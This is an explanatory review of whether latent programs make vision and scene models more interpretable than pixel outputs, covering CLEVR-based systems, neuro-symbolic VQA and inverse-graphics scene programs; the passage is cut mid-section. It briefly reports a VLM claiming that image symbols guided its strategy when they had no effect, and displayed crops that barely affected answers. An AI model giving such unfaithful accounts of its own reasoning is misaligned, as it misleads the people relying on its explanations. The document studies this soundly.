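# Do Latent Programs Make Vision and Scene Models More Interpretable than Pixel-Level Outputs?

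## What latent programs are, and what "more interpretable" could mean

A latent program is executable code that a computer vision model infers from its input as an intermediate step toward its result. Another part of the system, the executor, runs the code to answer a question about an image or redraw a scene. Such systems belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines explicit symbols and rules with neural networks that learn from examples.

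Part of the appeal of latent programs is interpretability, which is roughly how well a person can understand what a model did. An ordinary neural network turns an image into an answer through a very large number of unnamed arithmetic steps, whereas a program has named steps in order, with a result after each. Many of the people who build models with latent programs conclude that programs make vision models easier to understand than pixels do. That claim is hard to test because "program", "pixels" and "interpretable" can each mean more than one thing.

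### Question programs and scene programs

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and returns an answer. In scene inference, the system receives only an image and recovers a description of the objects in it, their positions, and perhaps the pattern they make.

A question program is a latent program that runs on an image, or on a description of it, to produce an answer. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, work on a near relative of VQA in which the system judges whether a sentence about a pair of images is true. For "All the dogs are black" the program is:

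```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

It reads from the inside out. `find` marks the regions that contain dogs, `filter` keeps the black ones, `count` counts each set, and `equal` compares the two numbers. Each operation is a module, and a module is often a neural network in its own right: `find` takes a set of candidate boxes and assigns each a probability of holding a dog. The program together with these intermediate results makes up the trace. (For their experiments on images the researchers supplied ready-made programs, so as to test the modules alone. Normally a parser infers the program from the sentence.)

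A scene program is a latent program that redraws an image or scene when the executor runs it. Ellis, Ritchie and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images*, start from a careful hand drawing of a diagram. A neural network, backed by a random search, proposes a flat list of drawing commands: a rectangle with these corners, another with those. A further search then looks for the cheapest program that would issue the same commands, where cost mostly means the number of statements. It may build only from a domain-specific language, a small fixed set of operations such as loops, reflections and basic shapes. For one drawing the list ran to sixteen rectangles, and the search reduced it to three lines. In slightly plainer notation they are:

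```
for (column < 4)
  for (row < 4)
    rectangle(x = 9 - 3*column, y = 6 - 2*row, width = 2, height = 1)
```

Here `column` and `row` each run from 0 to 3, so the last line draws sixteen rectangles, spaced three units apart in one direction and two in the other. The flat list records where everything is, and the program adds that the rectangles form a grid.

The word "latent" separates programs that a model uses to reach its answer from programs that it writes on request. In *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026), a model sees a puzzle of twelve panels, six that obey a hidden rule and six that do not. The model picks the rule and explains it in words. Through a separate interface, it receives the correct rule and writes a program that draws new panels to match. Good panels would show that the model can put the rule into code, but not how it solved the puzzle, because the program played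 no part in solving it.

In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), agents with the same prompt can produce similar compositions through quite different drawing interfaces. The paper suggests that each drawing may decode some shared internal representation of the scene, though this is still a hypothesis. If it holds, the code is one expression of what the model inferred, and reading the code is not the same as reading the underlying representation.

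### Two things that "pixel-level output" covers

Some scene models output pixels, such as a reconstruction of the image or a segmentation mask, which labels the pixels that belong to each object. These outputs are easy to check because anyone can compare a reconstruction with the original and spot a missing rectangle, probably faster than they could work out what `9 - 3*column` comes to. But pixels leave out structure. Nothing in a picture of sixteen rectangles marks them as one pattern with one spacing, and nobody can turn a four-by-four grid of rectangles into a five-by-five one by changing two numbers in the image.

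A decision model outputs a word or a label, and the pixel-level output is a heat map that explains this answer by coloring the parts of the image that counted most toward it. Early explanation models for VQA produced only heat maps because standard methods make them easy to build, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024). A heat map can usefully reveal that a network ignored the object in question, but it doesn't show what the network did with the parts it used. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, but someone who saw only the husky map would take it for a sensible explanation.

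*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which heat maps helped participants notice image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

"More interpretable than pixels" can therefore refer to two comparisons. One is between a scene program and a reconstruction, which are two forms of result, and the other is between a question program and a heat map, which are two explanations of a decision. Success in one comparison does not imply success in the other. Programs also still involve pixels, since `find[dogs]` returns a set of boxes on the image and other modules return masks or crops. The program names each of these outputs and puts them in order.

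### A strong claim and a weaker one

In *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) survey systems that crop, mark up or redraw images while they reason. They make the strong claim that reading the generated code is reading the model's reasoning. They call the code a "transparent, deterministic, and human-readable reasoning trace" and a "glass-box" view of how the model solves a problem. They describe each line as a verifiable step in the model's logic, and say that in the early systems the program "becomes the explanation of the reasoning process".

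Their own formal description gives some grounds for doubt. It treats the model's choice of code as a draw from a probability distribution, conditioned on the image, the question and what has happened so far. So even if running the code is deterministic, writing it is not, and the code doesn't record why the model wrote this program rather than another. The description also allows the model to continue reasoning after it receives the program's output. If the executor's final value is the answer, the answer has to come through the program. But if a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, reads that value and then composes an answer, its answer need not depend on that value.

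A weaker claim is that programs only give people more places to check. In the system described in *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), a language model writes a short program for each question, and the executor calls existing vision models to carry it out. To answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets, the system locates those people, crops the image to one side of them, and uses a smaller VQA model to check the crop for a truck. Gupta and Kembhavi call the system "highly interpretable", but the benefits they list are more modest: a user can check the program's logic, look at intermediate outputs to find where an error arose, and step in. All of that could be true even if the VQA model in the last step were as opaque as any other.

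The difference between the two claims mirrors an older dispute. Rudin argues that people should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and instead build inherently interpretable ones, whose explanations are faithful to what they compute. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. A program whose steps are neural networks is far less simple. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further and warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, a warning that applies equally to programs. Attention maps, which display the weights a network assigns to parts of its input, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this.

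### Four tests

Readability is how clear a person finds the program or trace, whether or not it is true of the model. It depends heavily on names, so not every program is readable. *Structure over Pixels* (2026) describes a system that builds its "visual programs" from learned numerical codes and uses longer programs for richer scenes. The length may be informative, but people can't read the codes the way they read `find[dogs]`.

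Forward prediction tests whether a person who has seen an explanation can predict what the model will do. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had people guess whether a VQA model would answer correctly and, in a second task, guess its exact answer. People can also get better at prediction without an explanation. Fifty practice rounds with feedback raised their accuracy at guessing the exact answer from about 21% to 51%, while heat maps brought no significant gain.

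Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it must be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and a critic can always find a counterexample to perfect faithfulness. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) separates soundness from completeness. An explanation is sound if what it contains is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. The dogs program could be perfectly sound and still leave out everything that happens inside `find`.

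Correctability is whether a person can use the program to find and repair an error. This idea also comes from Kulesza and colleagues, who want users to correct a system through the explanation it gives them. Their prototype sorted messages into folders, showed users the words behind each decision, and let them adjust each word's weight. Participants who used it understood the system 52% better than those who used a conventional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The prototype used a simple word-counting classifier, so these results are weak evidence about vision. But the principle transfers easily. In the grid program, for example, changing a 4 to a 5 adds a row or a column.

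A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A complete printout of a network's weights and code would be entirely faithful but useless to a reader. A model's written reasoning can also be clear but false about the model. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) examines whether symbols in an image can steer how a VLM approaches a task. In its experiments, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote that the symbols had guided its strategy, even where they had no effect on its behavior.

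Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to distinguish an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness. The system explains its answers by highlighting words in a text, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to predict failures well from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

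A program can also be correctable without explaining how the neural network recognized the image. Editing the loops in the grid program changes the picture, but the loops played no part in how the network recognized the rectangles, because the search produced them afterwards.

### Faithful is not the same as correct

A trace is correct if it matches the image and faithful if it matches the model's computation. Suppose a program counts dogs, `find` returns three boxes, one of them around a cat, and the system answers "three". The trace is incorrect but faithful, because the system did count the cat. This is the best case for the weaker claim, since a person who looks at the boxes can see what went wrong.

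The opposite case, in which a model displays a step that barely affects its answer, is more troubling. Many recent VLMs zoom in on part of an image before they answer, and they display the crop. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced such crops with the wrong region of the image and found that accuracy hardly changed. A crop can therefore show the right object and still have almost no effect on the answer.

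Researchers confusingly use "faithful" for both properties. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, call a step faithful if it describes the image accurately. They find that models can answer correctly after inventing visual details and incorrectly after describing the image accurately. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, call a crop faithful if it contains the object in question. Subramanian and colleagues apply the word to modules that perform the operation they are named for, judged by whether their outputs are correct. In one of their examples, a network rightly rejects "All the dogs are black" although `find[dogs]` has missed a dog. The code misleads a reader about what `find` does, but the full trace, which includes the boxes, shows the missed dog.

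Checking whether a displayed step is correct can still show that it is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. Hou and colleagues took the questions that two image-cropping models had answered correctly and checked whether any crop contained the target object. At least one crop did in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. When no crop contained the object, the crops cannot have been the evidence for the answer, which must have come from the full image (which the model still had), clues in the answer options, or luck. When a crop did contain the object, the check does not show whether the model used it.

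### Which evidence bears on which test

| Kind of evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' demonstrations | Readability, and correctability in the chosen cases | How typical those cases are |
| Studies of people | Readability, forward prediction, correctability | Faithfulness |
| Checks of each step against the image | Correctness; faithfulness, when a wrong step accompanies a right answer | Whether the model used a correct step |
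| Theory | Whether training can rule out reasoning shortcuts, in which symbols fit the answers but carry unintended meanings | What a particular model learned |
| Audits of programs that language models write | Whether the code asks what the user asked | Whether each module did its job |
| Interventions, which change one intermediate result | Faithfulness, and whether a user's edit would take effect | Readability, and whether the original step was correct |

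The row for studies of people has a gap because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. One kind of forward prediction, in which people see only the input and the explanation, is nearly an exception. If they then reach a different decision from the model's, either they misread the explanation or it fails to describe the model. Reaching the same decision proves less, since the model may have reached it differently.

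Another weakness of step checks is that someone, or often another model, has to decide what each step should have produced. The best automatic judge that Uppaal and colleagues tested correlated at 0.69 with human annotators on whether steps fit the image. They treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable, but a correlation of 0.69 still leaves room for a fair number of disputed steps.

Interventions bear most directly on the strong claim because they test whether the answer depends on the step. However, a null result on some inputs may not hold for others. Liu and colleagues note that extra visual evidence often adds little on easy questions, and a model that can answer from the whole image does not need the crop. The same model might rely on its crops when the object is tiny. This is a practical reason to grade faithfulness by task and type of input, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, rather than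 give a whole system a single verdict.

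## Programs that answer questions about images

Researchers can check whether a model has found the right program for a question only if they know what that program is. They usually don't know it for ordinary photographs and questions in people's own words. Most early work on question programs therefore used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes in which every question comes with its program.

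### CLEVR, where the program comes before the question

For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used software to generate 100,000 images and almost a million questions. Each image contains three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders. Each object has one of two sizes, one of two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colors. The software picks the objects and their positions at random and then renders the picture. It also keeps a scene graph, a record of every object with its attributes and its spatial relations to the others.

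The software generates each question from a program, so the program for every question is known. The dataset has 90 question families, each with one program template and about four sentence templates. The software picks a family, fills in blanks such as the color, runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and writes the question using one of the sentence templates. For example, "How many red things are there?" is the English version of `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. The software discards questions that have no single answer in the scene or that contain a redundant part, such as "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there is only one cube.

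Johnson and colleagues meant CLEVR as a diagnostic tool. They warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on the benchmark but fail on real images.

### One question worked by hand

Take an invented scene of five objects, and the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?"

| Object | Size | Color | Material | Shape | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
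| 1 | large | red | rubber | cube | 1 |
| 2 | small | blue | metal | cube | 2 |
| 3 | small | red | metal | cylinder | 3 |
| 4 | large | gray | rubber | sphere | 4 |
| 5 | small | red | metal | cube | 5 |

In CLEVR's notation the program is:

```
count(filter_shape(cube, filter_color(red,
  relate(left, unique(filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))
```

Like the dogs program earlier, it runs from the inside out:

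| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` (all objects) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | `filter_shape[sphere]` | 4 |
| 3 | `unique` (checks that exactly one object is left) | object 4 |
| 4 | `relate[left]` (everything left of that object) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | `filter_color[red]` | 1, 3 |
| 6 | `filter_shape[cube]` | 1 |
| 7 | `count` | 1 |

The answer is 1. Leaving out step 4, 5 or 6 would change it to 2, but an error in step 2 might not change it. If a system mistook the cylinder for the sphere, step 4 would return objects 1 and 2, the two filters would leave only object 1, and the answer would still be 1.

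Johnson and colleagues measured how often a question is easier than it looks. They removed operations from each question's program to find the smallest program that still gave the same answer in that scene, which they call the effective question. In this example, the effective question is "How many red cubes are left of anything?", which has five operations instead of seven. On questions about an object's attributes, the models of 2016 made more errors as the effective question got longer, while the length of the full question seemed to make no difference. A right answer to a long question is therefore weak evidence that a model carried out every step.

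### Neural modules that pass heat maps

Anyone can run the worked program on a table, but a model receives only pixels. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, proposed building a new network from neural modules for each question. An off-the-shelf grammar parser supplies the layout. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two `attend` modules make heat maps of the red shapes and the circles, `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle map upward, `combine` keeps the overlap, and `measure` turns the result into yes or no. The modules train together on questions and answers, without labels showing `attend[red]` which regions are red.

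Andreas and colleagues call their approach "crucially not logical" because, although the layout looks like a logical formula, the values stay continuous until the final answer. Their full system also combines the module network's output with the prediction of a second network that reads only the question. That network can learn that "brown" is a reasonable guess for the color of a bear, whatever the image shows. This probably improves accuracy, but a reader who sees a heat map centered on the bear can't tell how much the answer depended on that part of the image.

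### Johnson et al.: a learned program, still run by neural modules

The grammar parser failed on CLEVR's long questions. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a network that learns to generate programs. Later papers call this system IEP.

IEP has two parts. The program generator converts the question into a program, which is a sequence of operations. The execution engine connects one module per operation, in the program's order, and runs the result on the image. A classifier then uses the last module's output to pick an answer from a fixed list.

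The generator first learns to turn questions into programs from a small set of questions with annotated programs. It then stays fixed while the modules learn from a much larger set of questions, images and answers. Finally, both parts train together by reinforcement learning. The generator tries out programs, and those that lead to right answers become more likely.

A person can read IEP's program, but not its intermediate results. Every module with one input has the same generic design, and each module outputs 128 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, about 25,000 values in all. In the worked example, `count` would return another stack of grids for the classifier to process, rather than the number 1. The modules have meaningful names, but nothing in the architecture makes a module do what its name describes.

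Johnson and colleagues (2017) concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions", and offered pictures as evidence. For several questions, they mapped how strongly the answer scores responded to each part of the last grid of features, and the highlights fell on the right objects. When they swapped one operation, such as left for right, both the highlights and the answer changed. The swaps do test the claim, since they show the effect of changing the program, but a handful of selected examples can't support such a general conclusion.

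Pictures of this kind are even less reliable for steps in the middle of a program. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, made one for a step that should pick out a brown cylinder. The picture changed when they replaced a later module for identifying color with one for identifying size. The earlier step had not changed, so the picture can't have reflected that step alone.

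Mascharka and colleagues return to heat maps in their own design. Modules that locate objects pass on a single mask, with a value between 0 and 1 at each point of the image. `And` takes the smaller of two values at each point and `Or` the larger, so neither needs training. The researchers noticed stray background regions in the masks and used the masks to refine the model, raising its accuracy from 98.7% to 99.1%. Stack-NMN, another network from 2018, also passes heat maps and needs no annotated programs.

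They count a module's output as interpretable if it highlights the correct region, which is a test of correctness. But the design also gives some support for faithfulness, because the displayed mask is the same one the next module receives. The support is only partial because most modules also receive features of the whole image, and how they use those features remains hidden.

### NS-VQA: an object table and ordinary code

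Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, removed neural networks from program execution. In their system, NS-VQA, a scene parser finds the objects in the image and records each one's size, shape, material, color and coordinates in a table much like the one above. A question parser writes the program. The executor, which is ordinary Python code, runs the program on the table, so `count` returns an actual number.

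One trace they print is for a question about the material of a gray ball that is the same size as the cylinder. The program identifies the cylinder as object 3, finds that objects 1 and 4 match its size, keeps object 1 because it is gray, confirms that it is a sphere, and returns "rubber".

This is the best case for the strong claim that reading the program is reading the model's reasoning. Python computes the answer using only the table and the program, so from that point on the trace is the computation. The design guarantees this except when an operation receives the wrong type of input. The executor then raises an error, and the system picks a possible answer at random.

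Both parsers are still neural networks, however, so the table may list an object as a cube without recording how the scene parser reached that label. Yi and colleagues ran into this problem on CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR with two halves. In the first half, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The second half swaps the two sets of colors. After training on the first half, NS-VQA answered 99.8% of questions correctly there but only 63.9% in the second half, because the scene parser had learned to recognize shapes partly by their color. Its tables for the first half could therefore list the correct shape because of the object's color, and nobody could have seen this by reading them.

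Splitting the system into parts did make the fault easy to repair. Yi and colleagues trained a new shape recognizer on gray-scale images, again from the first half only, without changing the question parser or the executor. Accuracy in the second half rose to 98.4%. They also tried the scene parser on photographs of paper boxes and rolls, where it found most objects but sometimes listed a shadow as one, an error that is easy to spot in a table.

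### NS-CL: concepts learned from answers

NS-VQA needs training images in which a person or software has labeled every object. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, NS-CL, that instead learns the meanings of words like "red" and "cube" from questions and answers. NS-CL still relies on a pretrained detector to outline the objects in the image, and on researchers to supply the domain-specific language and the list of words that name concepts.

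NS-CL describes each object by a vector, a long list of numbers. A learned operation for each attribute, such as `ShapeOf`, translates the object's vector into a space where every shape word has a vector of its own. The closer the two vectors point in the same direction, the more likely the word applies:

```
P(object is a cube) = sigmoid((cosine(ShapeOf(object), v_cube) - shift) / scale)
```

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the shift and scale are constants.

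A set of objects then becomes a list of probabilities. For the five-object scene, `filter_shape[sphere]` might return 0.02, 0.01, 0.06, 0.97 and 0.01. The executor is fixed code, as in NS-VQA, but it works with these probabilities. This lets training trace a wrong answer back through the program and adjust the vectors that contributed to it.

The question parser also learns from answers alone, so a wrong program can be rewarded for giving the right answer. If a scene contains one red object, many programs will find it. Mao and colleagues search for all the programs that give the right answer and favor those to which the parser already assigns higher probability. Wrong programs that fail on other scenes gradually become less probable, but the method can't remove one that never fails in training.

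The order of lessons mattered a great deal for NS-CL, which starts with simple questions about scenes of three objects. When the researchers removed the gradual increase in the number of objects, its visual part did no better than random guessing.

A person can read the program and see how confident the system is about each object at each step. The system also raises an exception for a question like "What's the color of the cylinder?" if the scene has two cylinders. The object vectors and the meanings of the words remain neural. Mao and colleagues tested these meanings fairly directly. On objects in new scenes, NS-CL assigned colors, shapes, sizes and materials with about 99% accuracy. On one-concept questions such as "How many red objects are there?", it scored 98.7%, while IEP, which has no separate representation of each object, scored 90.6%. These tests measure what a word means to the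 system better than overall accuracy does, because the system can answer a long question correctly despite a wrong step.

The advantage disappeared on photographs. On VQS, a dataset of questions about natural images, NS-CL scored 44.3%, while two networks that use no explicit program scored 43.9% and 46.2%.

### The program as an unknown quantity

IEP and NS-VQA commit to a single program for each question. Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, treat the program as a latent variable in the statistical sense, an unknown that the model must infer. With *i* for the image, *x* for the question, *z* for the program and *a* for the answer, their model is:

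```
p(x, z, a | i) = p(z) * p(x | z) * p(a | z, i)
```

The first factor is how likely a program is before the question is known. The second is how likely the program is to produce the question's wording, and the third is how likely it is to produce the answer when neural modules run it on the image. To answer a question, a separate network, *q(z | x)*, infers the program from the question, and the modules execute it.

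The question does not appear in the last factor, so once the program is fixed, the question's wording cannot influence the answer as it can in Andreas and colleagues' system. Vedantam and colleagues point to an earlier module network that reached 96.19% accuracy on SHAPES, a small dataset of yes-or-no questions about colored shapes, without any annotated programs. Information about the question leaked to the answer by another path in that network, so the programs "no longer carry the burden of explaining the observed answers".

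The second factor lets the model learn from questions that have no annotated program. It infers a program and then tries to reconstruct the question from it. Training maximizes the average, over programs drawn from *q(z | x)*, of:

```
log p(x | z) - β * log q(z | x) + β * log p(z)
```

The first term favors programs that preserve the question's meaning. The other two keep the inferred programs close to plausible ones. If β is 1, this average is a lower bound on the log-probability of the question. Vedantam and colleagues set β to 0.1 because lower values tend to work better for sequences, but the average is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

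The same model supports what they describe as a counterfactual query. They fix an image and an answer, and ask which programs would lead from one to the other:

```
p(z | i, a) is proportional to p(z) * p(a | z, i)
```

In the five-object scene, the worked program gives the answer 1, as do programs that count the spheres or the blue things. A program that counts all the red cubes gives 2. Vedantam and colleagues use the query to check whether the programs for one answer are consistent with each other, and whether a different answer leads to different programs. In their SHAPES example, the model gives several programs that lead to "yes" and, for the same image, a suitably different one that leads to "no".

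This probe is useful, but it depends on the model's own modules. If a module named `find[green]` responded to blue shapes, the query could return a consistent set of programs that name the wrong color. The query also finds programs that could have produced an answer, which does not show how the model answered a particular question. The published results of the query are again selected examples.

### Accuracy, program recovery and the cost in labels

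In the IEP paper, the best comparison model without programs scored 73.2% on CLEVR, and people scored 92.6%. By 2018, several systems scored close to 100%. The figures below mix results on CLEVR's validation and test questions.

| System | Annotated programs | Other help | Correct answers | Program recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEP (2017) | 700,000 | none | 96.9% | not given |
| IEP (2017) | 18,000 | none | 95.4% | nearly perfect with about 20,000 |
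| IEP (2017) | 9,000 | none | 88.6% | about half, as measured by Yi and colleagues |
| Mascharka and colleagues (2018) | 700,000 | none | 99.1% | same program generator as IEP |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 270 | 4,000 images with every object labeled | 99.8% | 88% with 500 programs |
| Vedantam and colleagues (2018) | 1,000 | all training programs, without their questions | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| NS-CL (2019) | 0 | object outlines in 4,000 images, a list of concept words | 98.9% | scored by running the programs on the true scenes |

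The drop from 700,000 annotated programs to none is impressive, but other kinds of help partly replaced the annotations. NS-VQA's 270 programs were three from each of the 90 question families, so choosing them required knowing the families. With one program per family, its accuracy was 74.4%.

Vedantam and colleagues also trained an IEP-style system on the same 1,000 programs. It answered 79.4% of questions correctly but recovered only 63.1% of the programs, so on at least 16% of questions it gave the right answer with a program that did not match the reference program.

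Some of those mismatches are harmless. Recovery usually requires an exact match, so a program that applies two filters in a different order counts as wrong. Yi and colleagues show one "spurious" NS-VQA program that finds the objects in front of a brown one and then intersects them with the whole scene, which can never change the result. But they also show IEP reaching correct answers with long programs that are wrong. Anyone who read one of those programs as an explanation would be misled, and the correct answer would make the mistake harder to notice.

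The traces printed in these papers show that people can follow a trace, but not how typical those examples are. For IEP and similar systems, they also don't show that a module did what its name suggests. Program recovery is stronger evidence than a few examples because it covers a whole dataset, but it only checks whether the program matches the question. Even when a program is recovered perfectly, its modules can do their named jobs badly, as Subramanian and colleagues later measured.

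All of these programs are also limited to what the domain-specific language can express. Johnson and colleagues (2017) asked people to write questions about CLEVR images that would stump a "smart robot". IEP scored 54.0% on these questions, and 66.6% after its program generator was trained further on similar ones. The project page for *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) gives the example "What shape is the object reflected in the blue cylinder?" CLEVR has no operation for reflections. IEP still has to generate a program, and for a few of the questions people wrote, the program seemed unrelated to what they had asked.

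### Vision-Language Programs: from drawn scenes to photographs

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to natural images by using a vision-language model (VLM) as the perception module. Like ViperGPT and VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi's system), Vision-Language Programs combine programs with large pretrained models, but they start from two small groups of images instead of a question. One group follows a hidden rule and the other doesn't. The system has to find a program that separates the two groups, and that program then answers whether new images follow the rule.

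First, the VLM generates a vocabulary of objects, properties and actions from the examples. These words go into a domain-specific language with two main perception functions, `get_objects` and `get_actions`. Each calls the VLM on one image and returns a list such as "candles, colorful". The other operations are ordinary code that checks whether something is on the list, counts items, or combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

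A search then looks for the program that classifies the examples most accurately, with a limit of ten seconds. It breaks ties by probability, which favors words that are common in the positive images and rare in the negative ones. For each word, the weight is proportional to:

```
(positive images with the word / all positive images)
  * (positive images with the word / all images with the word)
```

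With six images in each group, a word that appears in five positive images and one negative image gets 5/6 × 5/6, or about 0.69. A word that appears in all twelve gets 0.5.

For one puzzle about round objects, the result was:

```
exists_property(get_objects(IMG), round)
```

The same VLM without the program search came up with a complicated rule about abundance and misclassified one of the two test images.

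Across five VLMs and five datasets, four of them photographic, the programs beat direct prompting in 20 of 25 comparisons. The average gain for each VLM ranged from 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from the search, because no model improved on average when Wüst and colleagues gave the VLMs the same structured lists and let them state the rule themselves. The models date from 2025, so the size of the gain may differ for newer ones.

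The programs also make some errors easy to see. In a puzzle whose rule was "carry surfboard", one VLM's program, found from 20 example images, checked only whether somebody was holding something. It fit 96% of the examples, but a reader can see that it doesn't check for a surfboard. With 100 examples, the search found a program that included the surfboard.

In another case, Wüst and colleagues noticed that programs for a set of CLEVR-like scenes relied on the colors red and gold, which were accidental features of the examples. They deleted the two words from the vocabulary, and accuracy rose by 13.3 points. This is good evidence that the programs can be corrected, and stronger evidence than a printed trace, because they read a program, changed what it could use, and measured an improvement. But they had built the system and knew the dataset, so other users might not find the same fault.

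As in NS-VQA, ordinary code does everything after the VLM writes the lists, so the trace is faithful from that point on. The VLM itself is opaque, and it can leave things out. One VLM proposed "small" and "large" as useful words, then often omitted them when it described individual objects. A person can trace such an omission to a particular image, but not to its cause inside the VLM.

The language that Vision-Language Programs use for photographs also has no equivalent of CLEVR's `relate[left]`, so it cannot directly express "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" The programs do not represent objects individually enough to handle spatial relations well.

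## Programs that redraw a scene

A scene program has to account for the whole image, or at least everything its language can draw, whereas a question program can ignore most of the image, such as the spheres when it is counting red cubes. This makes a scene program easy to check by running it and comparing the result with the original. Many systems also use that comparison to find the program.

### Propose, run, compare, revise

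Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and inverse graphics recovers a description from an image. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces this goal to Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on scenes made of simple blocks. No formula inverts a renderer, so a system has to guess a program, run it, compare the rendered image with the target, and revise the program where the two differ.

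Yin and colleagues built VIGA, a system in which a vision-language model (VLM) redraws a scene using Blender, a 3D graphics package. The VLM writes code, Blender renders the scene, and the VLM moves a virtual camera around to find the main discrepancy before editing the code. For instance, to stop a basketball from cutting into a table, it compares earlier attempts at heights of 0.8 and 0.7 and settles on 0.75. On 27 Blender tasks, VIGA's scores were on average more than double those of VLMs that wrote the code in one attempt.

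A good match can't be the only goal, because a program that copied the image pixel by pixel would match perfectly and explain nothing. Bayes' rule adds a second consideration:

```
p(program | image) ∝ p(image | program) * p(program)
```

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood, `p(image | program)`, is high when the program's drawing fits the image, allowing for noise or a shaky hand. The prior, `p(program)`, is how plausible the program is before seeing the image. Many programs can draw the same image, and the prior determines which of them is most probable. It usually favors short programs, on the theory that a program can be short only if it exploits a real pattern. But researchers choose the prior, or at least the features that go into it, so the structure in a scene program partly reflects their idea of a good description.

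### One grid of dots, written three ways

Take an invented image, 12 pixels wide and 9 high, with three rows of four dots. As pixels, with 1 for a dot and 0 for background, it is:

```
000000000000
010010010010
000000000000
000000000000
010010010010
000000000000
000000000000
010010010010
000000000000
```

As drawing commands, with positions counted from 0 at the top left, it is:

```
dot(1,1)  dot(4,1)  dot(7,1)  dot(10,1)
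dot(1,4)  dot(4,4)  dot(7,4)  dot(10,4)
dot(1,7)  dot(4,7)  dot(7,7)  dot(10,7)
```

And as a nested loop it is:

```
for (row < 3)
  for (column < 4)
    dot(x = 3*column + 1, y = 3*row + 1)
```

| Form | Size | What it states | What changing one number does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 108 numbers | The brightness of each point | Removes a dot or adds a speck |
| Drawing commands | 12 commands | That there are twelve dots, and where each one is | Moves one dot |
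| Nested loop | 3 lines | The number of rows and columns, and the spacing | Turning the 4 into a 3 removes a column; turning `3*column` into `2*column` moves nine dots |

Some edits are easier in the list of commands than in the loop. To move a single dot, a person changes one number in the list, but the loop has no number for that dot, so they would have to break up the pattern. The grid is also obvious from the picture, without the loop.

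A system ranks the loop above the list because of its prior, the probability it assigns to each program before looking at the image. Ellis and colleagues, whose system turns hand drawings into programs, set the prior proportional to exp(-penalty), where each drawing command or loop adds 1 to the penalty. Each additional spacing adds a third of a point, but this grid has the same spacing in both directions. The list has a penalty of 12 and the loop has a penalty of 3, so the prior makes the loop e⁹, or about 8,100, times as probable as the list.

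Suppose someone draws the grid by hand and places one dot slightly too far to the right. A list that records the dot's actual position might fit the drawing 100 times better than the loop does, but the loop would still be about 81 times as probable as the list. Favoring the loop is correct if the dot was misplaced by accident, but not if the person meant to put it there.

### Ellis et al.: from a drawing to commands to a program

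The system of Ellis and colleagues gets from pixels to loops in two stages, with the list of drawing commands in between.

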